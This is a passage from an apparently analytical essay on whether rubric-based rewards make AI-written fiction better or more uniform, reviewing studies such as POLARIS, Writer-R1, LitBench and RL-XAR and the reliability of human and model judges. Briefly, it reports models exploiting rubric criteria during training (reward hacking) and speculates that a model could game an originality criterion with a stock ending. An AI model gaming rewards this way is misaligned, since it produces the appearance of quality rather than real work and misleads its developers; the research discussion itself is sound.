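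| Writer-R1 (larger version) | A new one for each request, usually with 5 to 8 scales | Prompt, choosing examples, reward | 0.70 to 0.88 | A specially trained model |
| POLARIS | One for all stories, with 6 strengths and 10 faults | Reward | 59.2 to 70.3 | GPT-5.4 |

The scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared across rows. The main results in all three papers concern the quality of individual pieces, and none includes a measure of how much a model's stories resemble one another.

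Huang and colleagues, who built Rubicon, found that training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often made the model worse overall, so they trained on creative tasks in a second stage. Their reward can do more than add up weighted scores. A serious failure can cancel all the other points, extra points on one criterion can count for less and less, and the formula can account for how one criterion affects another.

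In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues studied answers with suspiciously high rewards, then wrote another rubric to penalize the tricks they found. This made longer training possible, but the method depends on someone noticing the pattern. They might not notice a harmless-looking opening shared by a thousand stories if none of those stories had a suspiciously high reward.

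Rubicon's developers also say that its writing is less formulaic, and they give sample answers, some of which are meant to show the effect of their rubric for plain narrative. But one of these samples still uses ornate language. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model produced a piece called "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", in which the alpine wind "ceased its whisper". Even if such a rubric worked completely, it could make writing uniform by replacing one stock voice with another, because every answer would have the same calm narrator and restrained sentences.

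Writer-R1 uses a separate rubric for each request instead of a single style rubric. A language model proposes 15 to 20 qualities to judge, then merges them into a shorter list. Zhao and colleagues wanted at least half of the proposed qualities to be specific to the request, and tried to separate requirements from optional choices of style. Four human experts preferred the larger version to the original model, by 0.741 to 0.592.

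Such rubrics should leave room for different stories, but other parts of the training may not. Qwen3-32B wrote the additional prompts, the rubrics and the example answers, and then served as the judge during reinforcement learning. Writer-R1 was therefore trained to imitate one model's writing and then to score well when judged by that same model. The Olmo results suggest that imitating so narrow a source could reduce variety before the rubric reward had any effect. If Writer-R1's stories did become more alike, the rubric would be only one possible cause.

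### POLARIS and purple prose

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative experiment about fiction. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,388 prompts, each derived from a published short story, and scored every story with the same rubric. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths: fulfilling the prompt, plot and pacing, character, voice, vivid scenes, and thematic and emotional richness. It deducts up to 151 points for ten faults, including generic language, overexplaining and predictability. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything else. Unlike the medical rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for including things, this one can deduct more points for faults than it can award for strengths.

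For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the training program added the published one as a sixth. The published story didn't affect the average or standard deviation of the group, but training pushed the model toward it according to this advantage:

advantage = 0.4 × (published story's reward − model's average) / model's standard deviation

If the model's stories scored 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the published story scored 0.60, the published story would be four standard deviations above the average. Multiplying that by a factor of 0.4 would give it an advantage of 1.6. The factor rose gradually to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps.

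On the team's own rubric, the model's score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for published stories. Training with the same rubric but without the published stories in the groups raised the score to 49.7, so the rubric reward produced most of the gain. A copy trained only to imitate the published stories fell to −60.6 and did much worse than the original model on outside tests, including the one in the table, where it scored 26.7. The comparison uses only one training run for each version, but the differences are large.

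Two people also compared pieces without knowing which model had written them. They preferred POLARIS to the original model in 67.5 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 55 to 80 percent. Although some of the pieces weren't fiction, this result and the large gain in writing that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found make it hard to argue that rubric training generally makes a small model's writing worse.

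Rajendhran and colleagues did find a fault that the rubric seems to have caused. Models trained toward the strengths listed in the rubric produced "systematically purple prose", so the team added overwrought language to the list of faults. The human readers still found some of the final model's writing too showy and overloaded with jargon. In one story, about a reformed hacker on a first date, the narrator describes "the firewall between me and social protocol".

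Zou and Xu predict a different fault, in which dutiful writers meet every constraint with the most obvious choice. These models instead overdid the qualities that earned points. If the excess was systematic, many stories must have shared it, so the rubric may have made them more alike in style. The paper doesn't report how alike they were, or whether the added fault restored any variety.

Other parts of the method could have made the stories more or less uniform. Rajendhran and colleagues turned off the KL penalty, so nothing in the training objective kept the model near its original range of stories. But the published stories came from 431 authors and gave the model a much wider range of writing to move toward. The team worried that the model's stories would get increasingly similar rewards during training, which would slow its progress. However, a ghost story and a comedy can both get 60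 points, so similar rewards don't necessarily mean similar stories.

### What a direct comparison would need to change

*RISE-RL* (2026), a paper on a modified form of rubric training, runs part of the direct test proposed earlier, in which copies of one model differ only in their reward. It compares three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained with ordinary rubric rewards, and one trained with the modified method. Each version writes six responses to a creative-writing prompt, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro compares the anonymized sets in pairs for variety of expression.

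Even a large difference between the original model and the rubric-trained one wouldn't show that the rubric caused it, because reinforcement learning with a holistic score might have had the same effect. Comparing expression could also miss the shared emotional arcs that the workshop paper found.

The other studies leave different gaps.

| Study | What changed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
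| Karouzos and colleagues | Training stage and data | The effect of any reward for stories |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Training stage | Which data or reward narrowed the fiction |
| Jiang and colleagues | The finished model | Whether the similarity came from training |
| Wang and colleagues | Confidence reward, with or without the correction | The effect of a rubric, and similarity between stories |
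| Rajendhran and colleagues | Rubric reward or imitation of published stories | Similarity between stories |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Weighted sum or holistic score from the same checklist | Similarity between stories |

None of these studies isolates the rubric's effect on variety. The last one comes close because it kept the model and prompts fixed, but it measured only quality, and its holistic judge still read the checklist. Training on the rubric would not necessarily reduce variety more than training on a holistic mark, which can favor one story over another even when a short checklist scores them equally.

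### Other explanations for bland prose

People who train language models mostly attribute dull AI writing to causes other than rubrics. In the Interconnects opinion piece *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, argues that post-training as a whole works against a distinctive voice.

One of Lambert's reasons is that style competes with helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims that are easier to measure. Developers also try to please the average user, which suppresses quirks that some readers would love and others hate. The people who produce training data often earn a fixed amount per item, so they have a reason to pass over rich writing that takes longer to read. And developers train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing expresses a clear opinion.

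These are one practitioner's judgments, not backed by measurements, and they would apply even if no developer had used a rubric. Hurried raters could make each piece duller, while trying to please the average user could also make different models sound alike. Lambert believes that base models can write very well because post-training hasn't forced them into a narrow style, but that they are unreliable. The Olmo results fit this reasonably well, since the base model's stories were far more varied but nearly always lost to the trained models' stories.

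If Lambert is right that style gets lost among other aims, a writing rubric might help by making style an explicit goal. But style could get lost again in a long rubric. In POLARIS, voice is one of 16 named qualities and faults, and a model can gain points on the others without developing a voice of its own.

Lambert also blames the market, arguing that developers won't sacrifice ability in mathematics or programming for slightly better prose. Lambert says OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, which wrote a little better than its predecessors, because it was slow and expensive. The piece mentions one partial exception, the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose creative writing won a lot of praise. Lambert supposes that the team took care over its data or training. Praise from readers who have seen only a few stories doesn't show how closely the rest resemble them.

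## How well rubrics measure finished creative work

Zou and Xu accept rubrics for scoring finished work, and most of the evidence that trained models write better also comes from scores of finished work. Those scores can be trusted only if judges agree with one another and are judging what the scores are meant to measure.

Measurement specialists call agreement between judges reliability. Reliability doesn't establish validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. If ten people ranked stories by length, they would agree perfectly, but their ranking wouldn't show which stories were good.

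### Experts without a rubric

The Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, gives judges no criteria. Several people make the same kind of thing, such as a collage or a short poem. Experts then rate the creativity of each piece relative to the others. They work alone, see the pieces in different orders and don't have to explain their ratings. A piece's score is its average rating. Cseh and Jeffries note in *A scattered CAT* that creativity researchers regard the technique as a "gold standard", though its reliability depends on how they carry it out.

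Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, report that reliability is usually above 0.70 and often in the 0.90s, where 1 is perfect. Their own experiment shows that raters can reach such figures without agreeing with experts. They had 205 students write science-fiction haiku, then asked ten published poets and 106 other students to rate them. Reliability was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22. Correcting for random error raises that correlation only to about 0.24, so the students were consistently rating something other than what the poets were rating.

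The students' higher figure came mostly from their numbers. If r is the average correlation between two judges, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the students, r is about 0.12. The formula gives 0.94 with 106 of them, but only 0.58 with ten. For the poets, r is about 0.3. A large panel can therefore produce a very reliable average even when any two of its members barely agree. A developer who uses a single language model as judge gets no benefit from averaging.

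The choice of experts also matters. When Amabile had three groups rate collages by 22 girls, the artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' but only 0.44 with the psychologists'. Experts and novices have agreed more closely on students' short stories, with a correlation of 0.71, than they did on haiku. Kaufman and colleagues treat experts as the final judges of what is creative in their field. Validity then depends largely on choosing the right experts, and this approach doesn't settle what to do when two qualified groups disagree.

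Because each judge reads the whole set, the technique may detect repetition that a judge who sees one piece at a time would miss. A poet judging haiku, for example, will probably give a lower rating to the twentieth one about a lonely robot. But the ratings are relative to the set, so they can't show which of two sets is more repetitive unless the judges read both together.

### Fourteen yes-or-no tests

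The Torrance Test of Creative Writing turns expert judgment into a checklist. It is named after the psychologist Paul Torrance, who devised well-known tests of creative thinking, not the Torrance who wrote about "criteria compliance". For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight writers and writing teachers how they would assess a story. The researchers merged the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned" and whether the story avoids clichés. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

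Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts for each story. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the rest from one-sentence summaries of the same plots, at about the same length. The magazine's stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, compared with 8.7 percent for GPT-3.5, 27.9 percent for GPT-4 and 30.0 percent for Claude 1.3. Those models are long out of date, so the pass rates are only of historical interest.

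Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how well the experts agreed on each test using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.41, ranging from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for originality of theme. The experts agreed better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using all 14 tests together.

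That comparison favors the total. A correlation ignores differences in strictness, so two experts could have a perfect correlation even if one always passed a story on three more tests than the other. Kappa would count those three verdicts as disagreements. The stories also differed greatly in quality. The magazine's stories passed an average of 11.9 tests and GPT-3.5's passed 1.2, so experts who could merely tell professional fiction from the work of a weak model would already agree well. Suppose each expert's totals varied by about 2.7 tests around the average for each source, and the experts didn't agree about which stories within a source, such as GPT-4's, were better. The correlation would still be 0.69. The experts may have agreed within each source, but the published correlation doesn't show whether they did.

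The language models were also poor judges, because their verdicts on the 14 tests didn't track the experts'. *CreativityPrism* (2025), which assessed 17 later models, kept a test only if kappa was at least 0.4 and a language model could stand in for an expert. To check the second condition, the researchers left out one expert at a time and tested whether the model agreed with the remaining experts more closely than the omitted expert did, allowing a small margin.

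Only five of the 14 tests remained: three on originality, one on perspective and one on the ending. The test for layers of meaning was dropped despite a kappa of 0.66, presumably because no model judge did well enough on it. Dropping unreliable tests makes a score more consistent, but the remaining score no longer covers characters, pacing or language, a problem called construct underrepresentation. Pressure for agreement also narrowed school tests, though toward spelling and organization rather than originality.

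*CreativityPrism* combines these five tests with other measures into a creative-writing score from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.21 for a small Qwen model to 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3, but they aren't comparable with the 2023 pass rates. The benchmark also scores novelty and diversity separately, since a model could give the same original answer repeatedly.

Researchers who adapt Torrance's work don't agree on what to measure. His original tests measured fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. *CreativityPrism* drops elaboration, following the current verbal version of the test. *CLIN* (2026), a test for short Persian literary texts, drops flexibility instead, because earlier studies found that it largely duplicated fluency. Torrance used "fluency" to mean producing many ideas, but in the writing test it covers pacing, coherence and a satisfying ending. Two tests can therefore measure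 different things under the same name, even if the judges for each are reliable.

### New criteria for every task

*WritingBench*, by Wu, Mei and colleagues, uses five criteria written for each of its 1,000 writing tasks instead of one fixed list. A language model writes the criteria, and people check them. A judge then scores an answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the average is the answer's score. To save money, the team trained a small model as a judge by having it imitate about 155,000 of Claude 3.7's judgments.

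Five trained annotators read pairs of answers to 300 tasks and picked the better one or called them equal. Scores based on new criteria for each task matched their choices 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 and 58 percent for scores based on two sets of fixed criteria. An earlier version of the paper, *WritingBench* (2025), gives slightly different figures but breaks them down by judge.

| Criteria | Agreement with people, ChatGPT as judge | Agreement with people, Claude as judge |
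|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | 69% | 65% |
| Fixed for each field, written by experts | 40% | 59% |
| New for each task | 79% | 87% |

This is good evidence that rubrics written for a specific task measure better. The experts' lists for each field did worst with both judges, so more specialized criteria may not always be better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tasks within a field were too varied for one list.

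The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence about fiction, because the 1,000 tasks include tender proposals, legal opinions and white papers, and 183 are in literature and the arts. The two answers in each pair also came from different models, chosen at random. When one model is strong and the other weak, almost any sensible criteria will pick the better answer. Choosing between two drafts by the same model is harder, and the study didn't test it.

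### Readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary readers' votes as its standard. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in answer to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* has a test set of 2,480 pairs, each with two human-written stories for the same prompt, and a separate training set of 43,827 pairs. A judge gets a pair right if it picks the story with more votes.

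Votes are a crude measure of quality, so the team left out stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. The winner also had to be the newer of the two, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. The winner was still the longer story in 65 percent of pairs, so the team discarded pairs until length didn't predict the result. A judge trained without this last step strongly favored longer stories.

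Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate untrained judge, at 73 percent. Small open models scored between 56 and 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judges trained on the votes reached 78 percent. When Fein and colleagues trained a judge to write out its reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72 percent. Zou and Xu's annotators had similar trouble when they tried to attribute an overall judgment to particular criteria. But the reasons in the training data came from GPT-4.1, which picked the right story only 70 percent of the time on its own, so the judge may just have learned from poor explanations.

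The trained judge did much worse away from Reddit.

| What the trained judge had to predict | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Votes on new pairs of Reddit stories | 78% |
| Preferences in a test that compares writing styles | 67% |
| Readers' choices between its favorite and least favorite AI stories | 56% |
| Preferences among the stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 47% |

For the third row, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge ranked them. Between 10 and 13 people then compared the judge's first choice with its last. These should have been the easiest comparisons in the set, but readers agreed with the judge only slightly more than half the time. Fein and colleagues think the result supports using such judges to improve AI writing. It seems to be better evidence that a judge can learn one community's taste without learning much about stories in general. Many of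 the winning Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues read had a twist or a clever joke, which other readers may not value as much.

Differences between readers might explain part of the drop. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five collections totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They reduced each story to 17 measurements, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion, then trained a separate program for each reader to predict that reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about themes, varied rhetoric and the story's emotional course. However, the experts and lay readers rated different collections, so differences between the stories may explain some of the contrast.

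Marco and colleagues also found that a program that allowed the measurements to interact predicted preferences better than one that only added them up. This gives some support to Zou and Xu's criticism of weighted sums when rubrics are used for measurement, a case they haven't pursued.

### Why QUIET's judges disagree

*QUIET* tries to avoid taste by asking about logic. Three language models judge how well each contestant's answers meet the mystery story's 20 constraints, and each of the seven groups of blanks earns:

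score = satisfy × (1 + surprise)

Both parts run from 0 to 1. A group with 0.8 for satisfy and 0.5 for surprise scores 1.2. The maximum for the whole story is 14. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.44, and the other 11 models scored between 7.46 and 8.69.

To measure how well the three judges agreed, Zou and Xu used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha was 0.27 across the 240 combinations of constraint and model, so judges scoring the same answer disagreed 73 percent as much as they would have with shuffled scores.

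An alpha of 0.27 isn't quite as bad as it looks beside the poets' 0.83, which describes the average of ten people. Two individual poets' ratings had a correlation of about 0.3. By the formula for panels, the average of three judges with an alpha of 0.27 has a reliability of roughly 0.53, and a model's total also pools 20 constraints. But the poets were judging creativity, while *QUIET* describes its constraints as matters of objective logic, closer to marking an exam than reviewing a book. Judges ought to agree on such questions much more than poets agree on creativity.

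Zou and Xu tested whether the scale caused the low agreement between judges. The judges scored the same answers on a three-level scale and a six-level scale, and alpha was 0.273 with three levels and 0.270 with six. They concluded that the judges were applying different standards, which a finer scale can't fix. Suppose a constraint requires the hero to have a job that ordinary people can't do, and a model makes the hero a skyscraper window cleaner who feels no fear. One judge might accept this, while another might object that ordinary people clean skyscraper windows every day.

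Zou and Xu concede that the yes-or-no items planned for the next version may not help much either. They could split the constraint into "Is the job difficult?" and "Could an ordinary person do it?", but the two judges would still disagree on the second question. Splitting would help if a judge had overlooked half of a constraint. Otherwise it could spread the same disagreement over 56 questions. They therefore also plan to have human experts score sample answers at several levels and to show these to the judges as a common reference. This seems more promising, because it addresses the cause they identified.

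Alpha may also be low because most of the models did about equally well. When answers barely differ in quality, small differences between judges make up most of the variation in scores. The stories in *Art or Artifice?* differ more in quality, which raises measured agreement. This is one reason not to compare agreement figures from different tests.

Two of the three judges in *QUIET*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, are also among the models being ranked, and the third is closely related to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first. Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in yes-or-no judging, so this overlap could affect the ranking. Zou and Xu show that the ranking changes little under other scoring formulas, but every formula used the same judges. They have not yet compared the scores with expert readers' opinions, so the test's validity is largely unknown.

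### Comparing essays in pairs

Some schools mark writing without a rubric or a scale. In comparative judgment, a teacher reads two essays and decides which is better, then moves on to another pair. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the theory in the 1920s. Many teachers' decisions go into a statistical model, often the Bradley–Terry model, which Fein and colleagues also used for some of their trained judges:

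probability that A beats B = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the qualities of the two essays, which the model estimates from all the decisions. If essay A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C just as often, the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Teachers therefore don't need to compare every pair. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but if each essay appears in 15 comparisons, the teachers make only 750 decisions.

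The method removes differences in strictness between markers. A harsh teacher and a lenient one can give an essay very different marks and still agree that it is better than another. The method also helps when markers grow stricter as they work through a pile. If *QUIET*'s judges disagree mostly about how strictly to read a constraint, comparing answers in pairs might reduce the disagreement. It would help less if they value different qualities. The model places all essays on one scale, so for a mixed group of readers like the one Marco and colleagues describe, it would produce an average that may not match anyone's taste.

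A position on a scale doesn't tell pupils what to improve, and the best essay in a weak year still comes first unless teachers mix in essays from earlier years. One advantage is that pupils have no checklist to write to, though they could still study the winning essays and copy their form, much as teachers in Texas built lessons around the state's sample essays.

### When scores decide what people read

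A score affects writing once someone acts on it, even if no writer ever sees the rubric. Suppose a company trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the highest writing score. Scoring doesn't change any of the five, but the public will read only the released version's writing, and the company will probably build its next model on that version. Small differences in score are a poor basis for such a choice. For example, *QUIET* scores GLM-5.1 only 0.02 points out of 14 higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

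Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts works the same way on a smaller scale. With five drafts whose scores follow a bell curve, the best score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the chosen draft is on average only 0.58 standard deviations better than the mean. Selection still helps, but the winning score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. The correlation is also likely to be lower among one model's drafts than in benchmarks, which usually use stories by many writers or models that differ more. Readers shown the LitBench judge's best and worst of 64 stories agreed with it only 56 percent of the time.

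Selection can also make the chosen drafts more alike. Suppose 40 percent of a model's stories open with a woman at a kitchen window, and a judge picks one of every five drafts. If all the drafts are equally good and the judge breaks ties by choosing that opening, 92 percent of the chosen stories will have it, because that is the chance that at least one of five drafts does (1 − 0.6⁵). This happens even though the judge only measures finished work. If a developer then trains the next model to imitate the chosen stories, and it learns to open 92 percent of its own that way, almost all the stories chosen in another round of selection will have the same opening.

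Wu and colleagues used scores to select training data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers to about 24,000 writing requests, the small judge scored them all, and the team trained two models on the higher-scoring half. The final paper emphasizes how much these models improved on the originals. One rose from 5.64 to 7.44 out of 10, which put it ahead of GPT-4o. The earlier version, *WritingBench*, also reports results for the same models trained on all the answers.

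| Model | Before training | Trained on all the data | Trained on the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 7.43 | 8.46 | 8.49 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 6.35 | 8.45 | 8.49 |

Nearly all the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-R1, and choosing the better half of the examples added only 0.03 or 0.04 points. On a second benchmark, it added 0.01 for one model and nothing for the other. The selection was still useful because it halved the data without lowering scores. But Wu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the examples and to grade the trained models, so even a larger gain on their own test could have come from training on what that judge scores highly. Neither version compares how much the two sets of trained models repeat themselves.

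When scores are used as rewards, disagreement between judges also affects what models write. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on medical questions, using the same rubrics but five different judges. The copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training, so the gap between the best and worst copies was about as large as the worst copy's gain from training. The choice of judge affected style even more. In a smaller test, 97 percent of answers from the model trained with one judge reached the length limit, compared with 16 percent from the model trained with another.

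Averaging two judges' scores didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. Liu and colleagues raised the score to 0.347 by also ignoring the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the judges disagreed most. This is sensible in medicine, since a disputed answer may well be a bad one. In fiction, the stories that divide judges could include the most original ones, and a developer who left them out would give the model no reason to write more of them.

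## Training methods meant to keep quality and variety together

Most fixes for rubric training try to improve each answer. A smaller group rewards a model for answering the same prompt in different ways. The method in this group with the most striking results doesn't use a rubric.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward does most of its damage by misjudging the best answers. They start from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β). Suppose the reward ranks the untrained model's stories, and u is a story's place in that ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let q(u) be the place the story deserves. If the reward equals u, the trained model's average quality is:

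average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

Because exp(u/β) grows so fast, only the top of the ranking matters much. With β at 0.02, training with a reward that ranks every story correctly produces stories that average at the 98th percentile of the original model's work. Reversing the order of the best half lowers that average to the 52nd percentile, while reversing the order of the worst half makes no noticeable difference.

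A checklist often can't rank the best half of the stories because so many of them get the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each prompt's rubric using strong answers from other models. GPT-4.1 writes a first version, and a judge scores the answers with it. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or changes criteria to capture the difference between them. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

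They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with rubrics at several stages of refinement. In the table, "good" answers came from a small Gemini model and "great" ones from a stronger Gemini model, except in the last row, which used 16 answers per prompt from a wider range of strong models. The middle columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 picked the same winner between two strong answers.

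| Rubric | General requests | Health | Finance | Correct choice between strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

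The last column falls below 50 percent because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes. In longer runs in health and finance, models trained on less refined rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The model trained on the most refined rubric kept its gains until late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't confuse the comparison, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well a model learned to match GPT-4.1's preferences. The score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, is better evidence. It rose from 0.300 with the first version of the rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined version.

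The method addresses mediocrity, at least in advice and practical answers, but none of the tests was specifically about fiction. It could make uniformity worse, because it looks for good stories with tied scores and refines the rubric to separate them. If a refined rubric gave credit for sentences that shorten as the fog thickens, that would address Sadler's complaint about fixed lists, but the model would then earn a point for using the same device in every later story about Marta. The varied answers in the last row of the table help GPT-4.1 write criteria, but the trained model isn't rewarded for being equally varied.

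### Rubrics that prefer expert writing

Refining a rubric won't help if the judge already prefers the wrong answer. Researchers at Meta described such a case in a September 2026 blog post about "unslopping" AI writing. According to Novaknown's news report on the work, *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. Language-model judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the replacements were within about 15 percent of the original's length.

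Adding a rubric made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task, the AI sections scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose and to penalize experts for what they had deliberately left out. Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same bias in medical rubrics, which mostly rewarded answers for including things.

Meta's RL-XAR method treats expert writing as the standard. It pairs expert passages with a model's attempts at the same task, then revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts score higher. A developer trains the model with the resulting rubrics, collects its new attempts and repeats the process. In a preliminary check with 52 paper sections, the experts initially scored an average of 4.2 points below the model, but after seven revisions they scored 2.76 points above it, on papers not used in the revisions. *Aligning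 Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's longer paper from October, presents the method as a way to help AI research agents communicate with people.

The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way and scored it on rubrics that gave human writing a 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 for the best |
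| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.2 to 7.9 |

On sections of scientific papers, the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three rubrics. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, said on social media that they had "solved the AI slop problem", but the Wikipedia result alone makes that claim hard to accept.

Only 38 human judgments support the claim. In 18 of them, the researchers read sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. These samples are large enough to show an improvement. If the judgments were independent and readers had no real preference, a split as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur by chance about once in 760 sets of 18 judgments, and 19 to 1 about once in 25,000 sets of 20. But all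 38 judgments compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with a human expert or another company's model, so the scores near 10 depend entirely on Meta's own rubrics.

RL-XAR is a promising way to reduce mediocrity because it corrects a judge's preference for prose that covers everything, but it isn't designed to prevent uniformity. Although expert authors differ from one another, the reward scores each of the model's stories separately, so the model could still settle on one way of sounding like an expert.

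### Adding criteria one at a time

A model trained for a long time on one rubric can find superficial ways to satisfy it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, try to prevent this by changing the target during training. Their rubric for fiction has 13 criteria, starting with whether the story follows the prompt and ending with originality. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, for example, the newest counts for 50 percent and each of the other four for 12.5 percent.

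The judge also doesn't give scores. For each prompt the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on each criterion. A story's reward on a criterion is its share of wins:

reward on criterion m = (number of other stories it beats on m) / 7

The total reward is the weighted sum of these shares. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so a prompt needs 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are in use. A story can't raise its reward just by meeting a criterion that the other seven also meet, because the average share is always one half.

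Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps because of a smaller experiment, in which they trained each model on a single criterion, such as character development, for 200 steps. Performance on the criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This supports a limited version of Zou and Xu's claim, since training on one criterion past that point made the stories worse. It also suggests that the harm depends on how long training continues, which Zou and Xu don't discuss.

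The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and 200 prompts. The table shows how often each version's stories beat the original model's on FictionBench, a test of short fiction judged by GPT-5.2.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added over time, scores | 55.7% |
| Criteria added over time, comparisons in pairs | 73.9% |

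Comparing stories in pairs therefore accounts for most of the gain on this test. The order of the criteria mattered little. Motwani and colleagues put basic skills first, as a teacher might, but three random orders did as well or better, at 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 percent. On health advice, by contrast, the gradual schedule produced most of the gain even with ordinary scores, perhaps because a judge can score a factual criterion more reliably than one like "a clear plot".

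The evidence from human readers is much stronger than Meta's. Three professionals with experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing their source, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 percent of the time. They preferred it for interest and originality 66.1 percent of the time. They agreed moderately on which story was better, with a kappa of 0.548. They compared the trained model only with the original, so their judgments show that the whole method improved the stories, but not how much the schedule contributed.

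These results are good evidence that rubric training can reduce mediocrity in fiction, but its effect on uniformity is less clear. The judge compares stories on quality, not similarity, so eight nearly identical stories get the same average reward as eight completely different ones. The judge also has to pick a winner from every pair, so its preferences can decide between good stories that a short checklist would have scored equally.

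The criteria also stay the same for every prompt. The last one, "originality and unresolved mystery", carries half the weight for the final 100 steps. Its score is partly based on whether the story leaves readers with lingering curiosity, so a model could satisfy it by ending every story the same way, for example with an unexplained letter.

### Entropy and the variety of stories

Motwani and colleagues do report one measurement related to variety, the model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next word while writing. With their method, entropy ended training at 93 percent of its starting value, compared with 73 percent for the fixed rubric with scores. Pairwise comparisons without the gradual schedule lowered it to 83 percent within 300 steps. Their method also improved a score for repeated phrases, lowering it from 11.5 to 7.5, while the fixed rubric raised it to 13.6.

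This shows that the model hadn't collapsed to a single text, but the stories could still have been alike in every way a reader would care about.

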